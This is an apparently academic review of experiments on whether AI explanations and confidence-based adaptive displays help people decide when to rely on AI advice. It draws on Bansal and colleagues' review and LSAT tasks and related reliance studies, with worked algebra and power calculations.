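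We also can't learn much from the result about the value of adapting. Every screen the adaptive rule produces also appears under one of the two fixed rules, which always explain one answer or always explain both. If people treat each item separately, adapting can only combine the effects of those displays.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that accuracy did not improve because people still had to spot the errors the AI made with high confidence, and had to find the right answer themselves once they doubted the AI.

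### Right advice, wrong advice and the three tasks

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as in the pilot. The adaptive rule worked as intended on beer reviews. When the advice was wrong, it led to better decisions than explaining only the AI's answer, and when the advice was right, it led to better decisions than explaining both answers. The effect was smaller on the other two tasks.

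All the findings about wrong advice depend on very few items. The AI mislabeled eight reviews in each review task and missed seven LSAT questions, and everyone on a task saw the same ones. With a hundred readers per group, the data show quite precisely what people did with those eight reviews, but not what they would do with eight others. A single review with odd highlights could shift the result noticeably.

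Book reviews were an exception to this pattern. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing the score alone. Bansal and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's mistakes were easy to see, since most people working alone got those reviews right, and that feedback confirmed them. After a few such mistakes, participants may have become suspicious enough to resist even a persuasive explanation. One participant reported following the advice at first but stopping after two incorrect answers. A participant on the beer task did the opposite, deciding to accept every AI recommendation after getting several reviews wrong alone.

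The book review task also had few items that people often got wrong and the AI got right, whereas the beer and LSAT tasks had many. This would explain why advice and a score improved accuracy by only 2.2% on book reviews.

In their discussion, Bansal and colleagues add that the AI's errors correlated more strongly with people's errors on book reviews than on the other tasks. The claim that most people correctly labeled the book reviews the AI got wrong can still be true if they labeled those reviews correctly less often than the rest. The tasks also differed in the number of possible answers and the form of the explanations, and the researchers caution that these differences could account for some of the results.

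### How participants used the scores and explanations

After the main task, participants described in their own words how they had used the AI, which the interface called Marvin. Bansal and colleagues sampled about 30 answers from each group that received advice and sorted 409 usable ones into categories.

| Main approach | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Took the AI's advice as a starting point | 47% |
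| Decided first, then checked against the AI | 25% |
| Mostly ignored the AI | 22% |
| Mostly followed the AI | 6% |

Participants were more likely to mostly ignore the AI on tasks where it could help less: 30% did so on book reviews, 23% on beer reviews and 11% on LSAT questions. LSAT participants were also more likely to decide first and check the AI afterward. The LSAT screen kept all the AI's information in a separate pane, while the review screens showed highlights directly over the text.

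Ninety people, or 22%, mentioned using the confidence score, and the proportion was about the same whether or not they had seen explanations. Twenty-four of them described a personal cutoff below which they were likely to distrust the AI. One wrote: "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." The average cutoff was 83% for beer reviews, 89% for book reviews and 90% for LSAT questions, although one person's was as low as 65%.

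These personal cutoffs are close to the 89% at which the researchers' rule switched displays on reviews. Someone who already distrusts advice below that level doesn't need a counter-argument as a signal to be careful, though it could still help by pointing to the evidence for the other answer. Only 6% of the sample described such a cutoff, so this overlap can explain at most part of the missing gain, unless many others used one without writing it down.

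Participants mentioned the explanations more often than the scores. Of the roughly 330 people in the sample who had seen explanations, 138 said that they used them. Of these, 29 described using the highlights to skim the review, and only 17 described checking the AI's reasoning. One of the 17 noticed that Marvin sometimes focused on the wrong points and became more cautious as a result, which is how an explanation should work if its purpose is to help people catch mistakes. The count of 17 is probably too low, because people don't write down everything they do, but it is still small given that the explanations were meant to encourage people to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers suggest that checking was even rarer on the LSAT because it took more effort there.

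Another 54 people said they went along with the AI when they could not decide. Bansal and colleagues compare this with truth-default theory, a psychological theory that people assume a speaker is honest until something makes them suspicious. A low confidence score can raise that suspicion.

Participants liked the adaptive rule with expert explanations more than its effect on accuracy justified. The table shows how many agreed that the AI had helped them.

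| Group | Beer | Book | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 57% | 49% | 45% |
| Adaptive rule with expert explanations | 70% | 65% | 63% |

On the LSAT, the rule that always explained the top two answers was rated slightly higher still, at 66%. Ratings were lower for the explanations specifically. With the adaptive rule, 53% found the expert explanations useful on beer reviews, compared with 38% for the AI-made ones. On book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because they had not planned the analysis in advance. If the differences are real, a company that chose between designs by asking its users would pick the expert explanations, but this would not increase the number of correct decisions.

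### How far the result applies

The participants were crowd workers in the United States doing tasks that need no training. Bansal and colleagues were interested in decisions like medical diagnosis, but considered a large trial in such a field impractical. Experts might make better use of a counter-argument, because recognizing a justified doubt often takes knowledge of the subject, but they might also be more stubborn. The experiment didn't compare people with different levels of expertise, so it can't show how expertise changes the effect.

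The explanations are also dated. LIME only highlights words, and the researchers had to write the LSAT arguments by hand. Current language models can write a fluent case for either answer. The handwritten arguments are the experiment's closest match to such explanations, and they produced no gain either. *In Search of Verifiability* later found that, in most studies, explanations improved complementary performance no more than simpler displays did.

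Showing participants the advice before they had made up their own minds may have mattered more. Bansal and colleagues warn that this can cause anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they get. On the review tasks, a reader could hardly form an independent opinion with the AI's evidence already highlighted in the text. A counter-argument then had to undo an impression that the same screen had just created. The researchers suggest showing the advice after a first answer, or explaining it only when the AI and the person disagree. Either would preserve some independence, but people would lose the time they save by starting from the AI's answer.

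The experiment also tested only one threshold per task, so the null result at 89% provides little evidence about a threshold of 65%. A much lower threshold would limit the counter-argument to labels for which the AI's confidence was close to 50%. A larger share of the labels shown with a counter-argument would then be wrong, but more wrong labels would appear without one.

Finally, Bansal and colleagues question whether confidence is the right trigger, because it misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. They propose, but did not test, adapting to how often the person and the AI agree. The AI could then play devil's advocate and explain its doubts even when both favor the same answer.

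### Hiding the explanation when the AI is sure

No experiment found so far tests the pure show-or-hide rule and also measures accuracy. The closest is the smartwatch study by Wang and colleagues, although its users could open the hidden explanations with a button. The 44 participants watched 30-second videos filmed from another person's point of view, imagined being that person, and accepted or dismissed the action an AI assistant recommended. Each participant tried four versions of the display and saw ten recommendations in each, half of them at low confidence.

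To estimate the AI's confidence, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same request several times, then combined its stated confidence with how similar its answers were. On a sample of 27 videos, this combined score had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings of how likely the recommendation was to be right. The correlation for stated confidence alone was 0.17, which was not significant.

The fairest comparison for the adaptive display is a display that always showed the same short, structured explanations. Always showing them raised acceptance by about 7 percentage points over no explanation, while the adaptive display raised it by only about 1 point. The 6-point difference was significant. Hiding the explanations didn't save time either. Compared with no explanation, participants took about 2.7 seconds longer to decide with the adaptive display and 1.9 seconds longer when the explanation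 was always shown.

The button seems to have been part of the problem. Of the 44 participants, 30 complained about the extra effort, although 28 liked having more control over the length of explanations. Compared with no explanation, the constant display increased trust in the AI and satisfaction with it, but the adaptive display did not.

These results do not show whether the rule led to better or worse decisions. Participants judged whether a recommendation suited the person in the video, and there was no answer key to check their judgments against. Wang and colleagues also did not report acceptance separately for high and low confidence. Acceptance was 6 points lower with the adaptive display, but people may have dismissed good recommendations or correctly dismissed bad ones.

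Bansal and colleagues published their data, so one could roughly estimate the effect of the pure rule without a new experiment. The estimate would combine the score group's decisions on reviews above the threshold with decisions on reviews below it by people who saw the AI's answer explained. It would not include any effect of switching between the two displays. There is little reason to expect a gain, because explaining the AI's answer on beer reviews made people worse at handling wrong advice, and most wrong advice lies below the threshold.

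## Why a shift in agreement need not raise accuracy

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people under the adaptive rule agreed less with low-confidence advice than people who saw an explanation for only the AI's answer, but they were not measurably more accurate. Simple algebra shows how easily this can happen.

### From agreement to accuracy

With two possible answers, a final decision is right if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the person follows, and b the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Then

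accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

agreement = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the rate at which people agree with it in those cases, and b is the rate at which they agree with it when it is wrong. If a changes by Δa and b by Δb, accuracy changes by p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δb and agreement by p·Δa + (1 − p)·Δb. These formulas differ only in the sign of the second term, so accuracy can either rise or fall when agreement falls.

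People who agree with an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow 66.7% of its recommendations. Their accuracy is 100% if every recommendation they reject is wrong, but only 33.3% if every recommendation they reject is right.

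Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out this range for every level of agreement and AI accuracy. They also consider a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, so that a equals b. That person's expected accuracy changes in a straight line with agreement, at a slope of 2p − 1. Rearranging the formula adds discrimination, a − b, to their line:

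accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·agreement + 2p(1 − p)·(a − b).

When the AI is right more than half the time, people who start to agree with it less must get better at telling right advice from wrong to stay as accurate as they were. In a two-answer task, a well-calibrated AI is right at least half the time at every level of confidence. Making people equally more skeptical of right and wrong advice therefore cannot raise their expected accuracy, wherever the designer sets the confidence threshold.

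Schoeffer and colleagues apply their method to one of their own earlier experiments, in which the AI was right 57.1% of the time. When explanations highlighted features associated with gender, agreement fell from 59.6% to 56.5%, which is closer to 57.1%, the only level of agreement at which a perfect score is possible. But accuracy also fell, from 59.5% to 58.0%, because participants followed slightly less of the wrong advice (48% instead of 50%) and even less of the right advice (63% instead of 67%). These differences are small and could be noise, but they illustrate how an agreement rate can look more appropriate while accuracy falls.

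### The beer reviews worked through

The calculations below apply the formula to the 2021 paper's item counts but do not appear in that paper. The AI correctly labeled 18 of the 25 beer reviews below the confidence threshold and 24 of the 25 above it.

If a counter-argument lowers agreement by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong labels below the confidence threshold, the average reader rejects 1.8 more right labels and 0.7 more wrong ones. The reader therefore gets 1.1 fewer reviews right, which lowers accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on the low-confidence reviews and by 2.2 points overall.

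For accuracy to stay the same, the reader has to reject as many additional wrong labels as right ones. There are 18 right labels for every 7 wrong ones, so the rate of agreement with wrong labels must fall 18/7 (about 2.6) times as far as the rate of agreement with right ones. In every row of the next table, agreement below the threshold falls by 10 points, or 2.5 extra rejections per reader.

| Extra right labels rejected | Extra wrong labels rejected | Fall in agreement with right labels | Fall in agreement with wrong labels | Change in overall accuracy |
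|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 13.9 points | 0 | −5.0 points |
| 1.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | −2.2 points |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 6.9 points | 17.9 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 points | 28.6 points | +3.0 points |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 35.7 points | +5.0 points |

Bansal and colleagues plotted agreement separately for items above and below the threshold. Their plot would look the same for all five rows.

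The break-even ratio is p/(1 − p), so it rises quickly with the AI's confidence. At 60% confidence, agreement with wrong labels has to fall 1.5 times as far as agreement with right ones for accuracy to stay the same. At 88% confidence, which was still below the threshold, it has to fall more than seven times as far. Counter-arguments beside labels at 88% were the most likely to reduce accuracy, and a lower threshold would have removed them.

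### Following the AI too often or on the wrong items

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyzed the LSAT data from the 2021 experiment to find out which kind of mistake lowered participants' accuracy more. They started with an ideal decision-maker who always picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to be right. They then calculated how accurate this decision-maker would be if forced to follow the AI as often as the participants did. Any drop in accuracy comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between this result and the participants' actual accuracy comes from following it on the wrong questions.

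Participants in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss, and the adaptive group did about as well as the group that saw only the scores. A policy that corrected how often people followed the AI would have raised accuracy little on the LSAT unless it also changed which answers they accepted.

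The second loss is probably exaggerated, because the ideal decision-maker in the main analysis knows in hindsight which questions the AI got right, which no real participant could know. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar items together. They suggest that explanations should help people recognize where the AI tends to be right, whereas LIME and similar methods only describe how it reached its answer.

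### High-confidence errors

The adaptive rule gives no warning when the AI is confident but wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspect this is one reason accuracy did not improve. But it can explain only a small part of the result on the beer reviews, where the AI made just one high-confidence error. People who saw only the label and score made about 5.5 mistakes each, and at most one of those could come from that error. Preventing it for every reader would raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and by less if some readers already caught it. The other mistakes came from following wrong labels below the confidence threshold or rejecting correct labels at any confidence level.

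High-confidence errors matter more when the AI is overconfident or the threshold is low, because more of the errors then carry no warning. A general warning about confident labels is not a good remedy, because only one of the 25 was wrong. Accuracy would stay the same only if agreement with that label fell 24 times as far as agreement with the others. If readers became 10 points less likely to follow all 25, they would lose 2.4 right answers and gain 0.1, lowering overall accuracy by 4.6 points. Readers need evidence about the particular review to catch such errors without losing more right answers than they gain.

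### Doubt does not supply the right answer

A reader who rejects a wrong label on a beer review is automatically right, because only one other label is left. An LSAT question has four options, so a person can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one. Let s be the chance that someone who rejects wrong advice picks the right answer. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)·s.

Accuracy stays the same when agreement with the AI's wrong answers falls p/[s(1 − p)] times as far as agreement with its right answers, where p is the share of questions the AI gets right and s is the share of rejected wrong answers that people replace with the right one. The AI got 13 of the 20 LSAT questions right and 7 wrong. If people who rejected its wrong answers always found the right one, this break-even ratio would be 13/7, or about 1.9. If they guessed among the other three options, s would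 be one third and the ratio about 5.6.

The other reason Bansal and colleagues suspect for the missing gain is, in these terms, a low s. On the LSAT, a counter-argument can change s as well as b. It raises s if it supports the right answer and people accept it, and lowers s if it leads them to another wrong answer. Overall agreement and accuracy are not enough to separate these effects. For tasks with several answers, Schoeffer and colleagues' method cannot yet measure how many rejections led to a right answer.

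More recent evidence weakly supports this. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), on a task called RAVEN, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate. Adding an explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. On the same task, people shown explanations written by a language model often agreed with the AI when it was right, but recovered least often when it was wrong. Recovery roughly corresponds to (1 − b)·s, because a person has to both reject the AI's answer and find a better one. People recovered most often when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities, but the differences were not statistically significant.

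### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

A reader who stops trusting the AI below the confidence threshold has to judge those reviews alone. The AI was right on 72% of the low-confidence beer reviews, so ignoring it there raises accuracy only if the reader gets more than 72% of the same reviews right. People working alone were right on 82% of all beer reviews, but that does not guarantee they would beat 72% on the low-confidence ones. In Zhang and colleagues' income task, the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

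People who are equally accurate can differ in how much they add to the AI. For example, two readers might each get 20 of the 25 low-confidence reviews right without help.

| | Right where the AI is right | Right where the AI is wrong | Total alone | Best possible with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 14 of 18 | 6 of 7 | 20 | 24 |
| Reader B | 17 of 18 | 3 of 7 | 20 | 21 |

The last column assumes that the readers always know whether to keep their own answer or take the AI's. Reader A can then correct six of the AI's seven errors, but B can correct only three. A warning would help B correct the other four only if it changed how B understands those reviews. A counter-argument could do this by pointing to a sentence that B had missed, but a low confidence score alone could not.

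Bansal and colleagues note that an AI less accurate than the person it advises can still be valuable if its errors are independent of the person's, while an equally accurate AI may make the same errors. They suggest training the AI to do well where people do badly, which could help more than better explaining the mistakes both would make.

### Little room above the threshold

An adaptive policy could also raise accuracy by making people more willing to follow confident advice. On the beer reviews, a uniform 10-point rise in agreement above the threshold would add 4.6 points to overall accuracy. A rise of only about 4.8 points would therefore offset the accuracy lost from a uniform 10-point fall in agreement below the threshold.

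People already follow most confident advice, so following more of it can raise accuracy only slightly. If readers accept 95% of the 25 confident labels, the most they can gain by accepting the rest is 1.15 correct reviews each, or 2.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in the income task.

### No new information in the switch

When the adaptive rule adds a counter-argument, its appearance would be a useful warning to readers who couldn't already see the AI's confidence score. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time overall, but 72% of the time when the rule showed a counter-argument and 96% when it didn't.

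A reader who can see the score learns nothing more from the switch. If c is the confidence score and z records whether a counter-argument appears, then z depends only on c. The chance that the AI is right is therefore the same with or without z:

P(AI is right | c, z) = P(AI is right | c).

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a more general result about an ideal decision-maker, who knows how each piece of information relates to the truth and makes full use of it. An explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer cannot improve this person's decisions, because it only reworks information the person already has. Economists call such a reworking a garbling, which can lose information but cannot add any.

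The theorem needs careful reading, because it applies to the advice as well. An ideal reader with the whole review in front of them would gain nothing from the AI's label, yet in the 2021 experiment people did better with advice on all three tasks. Real readers miss things, and Guo and colleagues accept that an explanation can help them use information they would otherwise have overlooked. (It doesn't happen reliably. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions.)

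The counter-argument has a better chance of helping than the switch because its highlights can point out something the reader missed, such as a critical sentence near the end of a long review. The switch is based on the AI's confidence score, and a reader is much less likely to miss a score of 62.7%.

The switch could still prompt people to look at a score they would otherwise ignore. The LSAT could be another exception, because its screen showed rescaled scores. If the rule used the original scores, the switch would have given people a little information that the screen did not.

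### How small a gain the experiment could detect

In discussing its own null results, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) says that failing to find an effect is informative only to the extent that the design could have detected one. In one of its tests, the smallest detectable effect was larger than the entire error the treatment could have removed, so that null result showed very little.

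The usual measure is the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. By convention, "reliably" means that the experiment would find a real difference of that size 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gives the formula for comparing two proportions. For average scores in two groups of n people, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it becomes

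minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84)·√[(σ₁² + σ₂²)/n].

With about 100 people per group, and standard deviations of 0.05 for the score group and an assumed 0.06 for the adaptive group, the minimum detectable effect on beer reviews was 2.8 × 0.0078, or about 2.2 percentage points. That is roughly one review out of 50. The researchers' correction for running many tests raises this minimum, to about 2.8 points if there were ten comparisons, for example.

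The score group was right 89% of the time, which left 11 points for improvement. The experiment could have detected a gain of about 2.2 points, but a gain of that size would require a substantial change in behavior. Readers would have to reject, on average, about one more of the seven wrong low-confidence labels without rejecting any more correct ones. If they also rejected an average of half a correct label more, they would have to reject about one and a half more wrong ones.

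After an experiment, the confidence interval is more useful than the minimum detectable effect because it shows which gains are still plausible. The next table gives approximate intervals for the difference between the adaptive rule and the score alone, calculated from the published test statistics. The calculations assume that scores varied as much on book reviews as on beer reviews, and that individual LSAT scores had a standard deviation of 10 points.

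| Task and source of explanations | Estimated difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, LIME | −0.8 points | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Book reviews, LIME | +0.9 points | −0.7 to +2.5 |
| LSAT questions, researcher | +0.2 points | −2.6 to +3.0 |

The intervals are rough, and correcting them for multiple tests would make them wider. They also apply only to the reviews used in the experiment, because they account for differences between people but not between sets of reviews.

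Gains of about one book review or half an LSAT question per person are still plausible. The researcher's explanations for beer reviews did slightly better than LIME's. Combining the two published comparisons suggests that accuracy was about 0.3 points higher with the researcher's explanations than with the score alone, with an interval from roughly −1.3 to +1.9. The experiment therefore rules out a large gain on each of the three tasks, but it rules out a small gain only for the AI-made explanations of beer reviews.

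The counter-arguments could also have changed people's decisions despite the null result. Readers could have rejected 1.25 more right labels and 1.25 more wrong ones, as in the middle row of the earlier table, without changing their average accuracy. Testing this requires comparing agreement below the threshold separately for right and wrong advice.

Detecting a one-point gain in accuracy would take about 480 people per group, nearly five times as many as in 2021. Having each person judge more reviews would also help by making individual scores less noisy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a worked example about testing AI models, in which sampling more responses per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. For an adaptive rule, low-confidence reviews would be the most useful to add, because only they appear with a counter-argument.

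## How explanations work on uncertain and difficult items

Explaining only low-confidence advice can raise accuracy only if explanations help people when the AI is unsure. Items the AI is unsure about may be easy for people, and an item can be hard for people in more than one way.

AI uncertainty means that the model rates its answer as little more likely than the alternatives. User uncertainty means that people working alone often get the item wrong or disagree about it. Task difficulty here means how much work an item takes. People will disagree about a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even though it takes only a second to look at. A large maze takes minutes, but anyone patient enough will find the way out. A confidence threshold selects items by AI uncertainty alone, so it can select a digit that any child could read if the classifier is unsure about it.

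### When the AI is unsure

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, varied AI uncertainty and user uncertainty separately. In one experiment, 659 people each identified a single handwritten digit. In another, 665 people each judged whether a single Yelp review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and one group saw nothing else. The other three groups each saw one kind of explanation:

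- similar items that the AI put in the same class;
- highlights on the parts of the image or text that influenced the AI;
- stated reasons, which were a short description of the digit's shape or a list of words counting for and against each verdict on the review.

To measure AI uncertainty, the researchers ran each network 100 times with random parts switched off and looked at how much its answers varied. To measure user uncertainty, they had 30 people classify the candidate items without help. A digit counted as uncertain if at most 40% of these people got it right, and a review if at most 37% did. The researchers then chose items so that the AI was right on half of them at every level of uncertainty.

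The four displays bring the total to 32 combinations, with about 20 people in each. The table shows odds relative to seeing only the AI's answer, converted from the published regressions. Those regressions pool right and wrong advice and both levels of user uncertainty. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value of 3 would raise a rate of 50% to 75%. A dagger marks differences that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

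| Task and explanation | Agreement, AI unsure | Accuracy, AI unsure | Agreement, AI sure | Accuracy, AI sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, similar items | 3.7† | 2.9 | 3.8† | 0.2† |
| Digits, highlights | 5.3† | 1.3 | 0.3† | 0.9 |
| Digits, stated reasons | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3† |
| Reviews, similar items | 2.8† | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Reviews, highlights | 5.1† | 1.8 | 0.4† | 1.4 |
| Reviews, stated reasons | 2.7† | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

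When the AI was unsure, five of the six explanations made people agree with it more, and none significantly changed their accuracy. This is evidence against showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is below the threshold. However, the lack of change in accuracy is partly due to the design, because a uniform rise in agreement makes little difference to accuracy when half the advice is wrong. The best evidence for explaining an unsure AI's advice is the two digit results of 2.9 and 2.2, which were significant before the correction but not after it.

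When the AI was confident, explanations that showed similar items or stated reasons made people less accurate at classifying digits. With similar items, the drop in accuracy came from cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The digit classifier was right on about 99% of its test images, but the researchers selected images so that half of its confident answers were wrong. People would rarely see confident wrong answers in ordinary use.

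Highlights made people agree with the AI more when its confidence was low and less when it was high, the reverse of what a designer would want. Cau and colleagues could not explain this. Each explained combination used only one digit or review, so an unusual item, rather than the highlights, may have caused the reversal. But the reversal appeared in both tasks, which makes a coincidence less likely.

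The muddled explanations did little to show people that the AI was unsure. People who saw an explanation judged the AI "very confident" on 84% of the digits where it was sure and 78% of those where it was not. For reviews, the figures were 86% and 78%. Cau and colleagues therefore recommend displaying the AI's uncertainty. They also suggest leaving the explanation out if designers want people to be more critical of an unsure AI, which is the opposite of what a low-confidence rule does.

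Participants in these experiments saw no confidence score that they could weigh against a persuasive explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalyzed two experiments that did show one, in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. The reanalysis compared local explanations, which show how much each of the applicant's attributes contributed to the recommendation, with model-centric ones, which describe more generally how the model works.

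When the advice was right, both high confidence and local explanations made people more accurate. The regression implies that local explanations raised accuracy from 49% to 59% when confidence was low and from 73% to 81% when it was high. Cau and Spano conclude that explanations help most alongside confident, correct predictions, but the advantage of local explanations was about the same at both levels of confidence (p = .73 for the difference). The combination did best because both parts helped. With right advice and only two possible answers, accuracy is the same as agreement, so an explanation that merely persuaded people would produce the same result. The reanalysis had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind improves on a confidence score alone.

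The reanalysis had only 133 decisions in which the AI was both unsure and wrong, which is when a low-confidence rule matters most. The effect of explanations seemed to depend on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced overreliance among people who scored low on it and increased overreliance among those who scored high (p = .041). Cau and Spano suggest that high scorers may study an explanation closely enough to convince themselves of a wrong answer. The size of the effect is unclear. For low scorers who saw model-centric explanations, the paper's text gives an overreliance rate of about 28%, while its regression table implies 81% on the hiring task.

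### When people are unsure

Participants in Cau and colleagues' study were much less accurate on the items people found hard, but the researchers did not test whether explanations worked differently on those items. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this in Munich with 200 online participants. People read short biographies and chose one of five professions, such as surgeon or teacher. They all saw the AI's prediction, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

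The researchers wanted to know how hard it was to decide between plausible answers, which they call decision difficulty. They measured it by how much people disagreed when working without the AI. If a is the share of people who pick the most popular answer, then

decision difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8.

The score measures user uncertainty by how much people disagree, whereas Cau and colleagues counted mistakes. It is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when people spread evenly over the five professions. If 80% choose "surgeon", the score is 0.25, even if "surgeon" is wrong.

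Each participant classified nine biographies alone and another 19 with the AI, which was wrong on five of the 19. The analysis covers only the wrong advice, which was given on 14 biographies with difficulties from 0.10 to 0.66. On easy decisions, people who saw highlights followed the wrong advice less often than people who didn't. This gap shrank as difficulty rose (p = .039). Based on the published coefficients, it closed at a difficulty of about 0.5, where about 60% of people agree on an answer, and above that people with highlights followed the wrong advice slightly more often.

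This reversal is the least certain part of the result. When the researchers split the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the two groups did not differ significantly at any level. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, but for accuracy the interaction with difficulty was not significant (p = .118). Few of the biographies were hard enough to show a reversal clearly, and none was close to guesswork.

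Zhang, Buchner and colleagues argue that people need some idea of the right answer before they can check the AI's answer. Suppose the AI labels a surgeon as a physician and highlights the word "hospital". A reader who is sure the person is a surgeon can see that this is a weak reason, but it looks sensible to an undecided reader.

The choice of biographies may make explanations look more useful than they would be under an adaptive rule. The researchers left out biographies on which most people in a preliminary test made the same mistake as the AI. This makes sense for measuring overreliance, but results from the income task suggest that shared mistakes will be common under an adaptive rule. The study also can't show whether highlights raised accuracy overall, because it did not analyze responses to correct advice. Readers who became more critical may have rejected some correct advice too,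 and the break-even ratio determines whether the gain from rejecting wrong advice outweighs that loss.

### When the task takes work

Vasconcelos and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. Across five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes.

One set of studies varied task difficulty by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. A bigger maze takes longer to solve but still has one clear solution. In the first study, the AI was right on 80% of the mazes, and its advice was no worse on harder ones. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, while the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall. The highlights made no notable difference on small and medium mazes. On large ones they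 reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

The next study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). These contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they did no better than showing the exit alone. Overreliance was lower with highlights than with directions on both medium and large mazes.

In a small follow-up on large mazes, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed any wrong advice. The result shows that people will reject advice when they can see that it is wrong. But few designers could copy this display, and software that can detect the illegal step could withhold the answer instead.

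In the fourth study, a correct answer on a large maze earned either one cent or 50 cents, and people relied less on wrong advice when it earned 50 cents. The last study measured how much money people thought explanations were worth. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They put this in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, r the chance that checking will then lead to the right answer, V the value of a right answer, and k the cost of checking in the same units. Checking is worthwhile if

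q·r·V > k.

If an AI errs on one maze in five and checking always leads to the right answer, checking is worth up to 10 cents when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it earns one cent. Highlighting the path makes the AI's answer easier to check, but this helps little on a small maze, which is already easy to check.

### Whether the findings conflict

In the inequality, AI uncertainty raises q, user uncertainty lowers r, and task difficulty raises k. The Munich and maze studies both describe some of their items as difficult, but the ambiguous biographies in the Munich study take no longer to read than clear ones, and the large mazes in the maze study are not ambiguous. Explanations can therefore help on large mazes and fail on ambiguous biographies without the two results contradicting each other.

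A low-confidence rule selects items with a high q, and a high q by itself makes checking more worthwhile. How r changes is then crucial, as these invented figures show.

| Item | AI wrong (q) | Check succeeds (r) | Errors a check would fix (q·r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sure, easy for people | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| AI unsure, easy for people | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| AI unsure, hard for people | 40% | 20% | 8% |

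Checking the AI's low-confidence items fixes eight times as many errors as checking its high-confidence items if people find the low-confidence items easy, but less than twice as many if they find them hard. In that case, a modest increase in the effort of checking would cancel the advantage.

An explanation can also change r, depending on what it shows. When the path through the maze is wrong, anyone can see it cross a wall. The similar digits in Cau and colleagues' experiment were quick to look at, but they all came from the class that the AI had predicted, so they couldn't reveal that the class was wrong. Highlighted words fall between these two, since a reader has to know which words *should* matter to spot a mistake.

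The cost-benefit account fits other results less well. It predicts that people who find checking too much work will act as if they had no explanation. Yet explanations made people agree more with a low-confidence AI in both of Cau and colleagues' experiments, and possibly on the hardest biographies in Munich. To explain this, we also have to assume that explanations persuade people who don't check them, as the 2021 pilot suggested. Written directions through a maze evidently didn't persuade anyone, perhaps because a list of turns doesn't sound like an argument.

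The two studies also had different results on easy items. Highlights helped on easy biographies but not on small mazes. The benefit on easy biographies surprised the Munich researchers, who had expected people to need no help with easy decisions. One difference is that even the easiest biographies produced some overreliance for the highlights to reduce, while overreliance was already low on the small mazes, which every tester had solved alone.

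### Puzzles and law-school questions

The RAVEN puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) combined high user uncertainty with high task difficulty, but the experiment didn't vary AI uncertainty. Twenty-seven people solved up to 16 puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then could revise after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap over the image.

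| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
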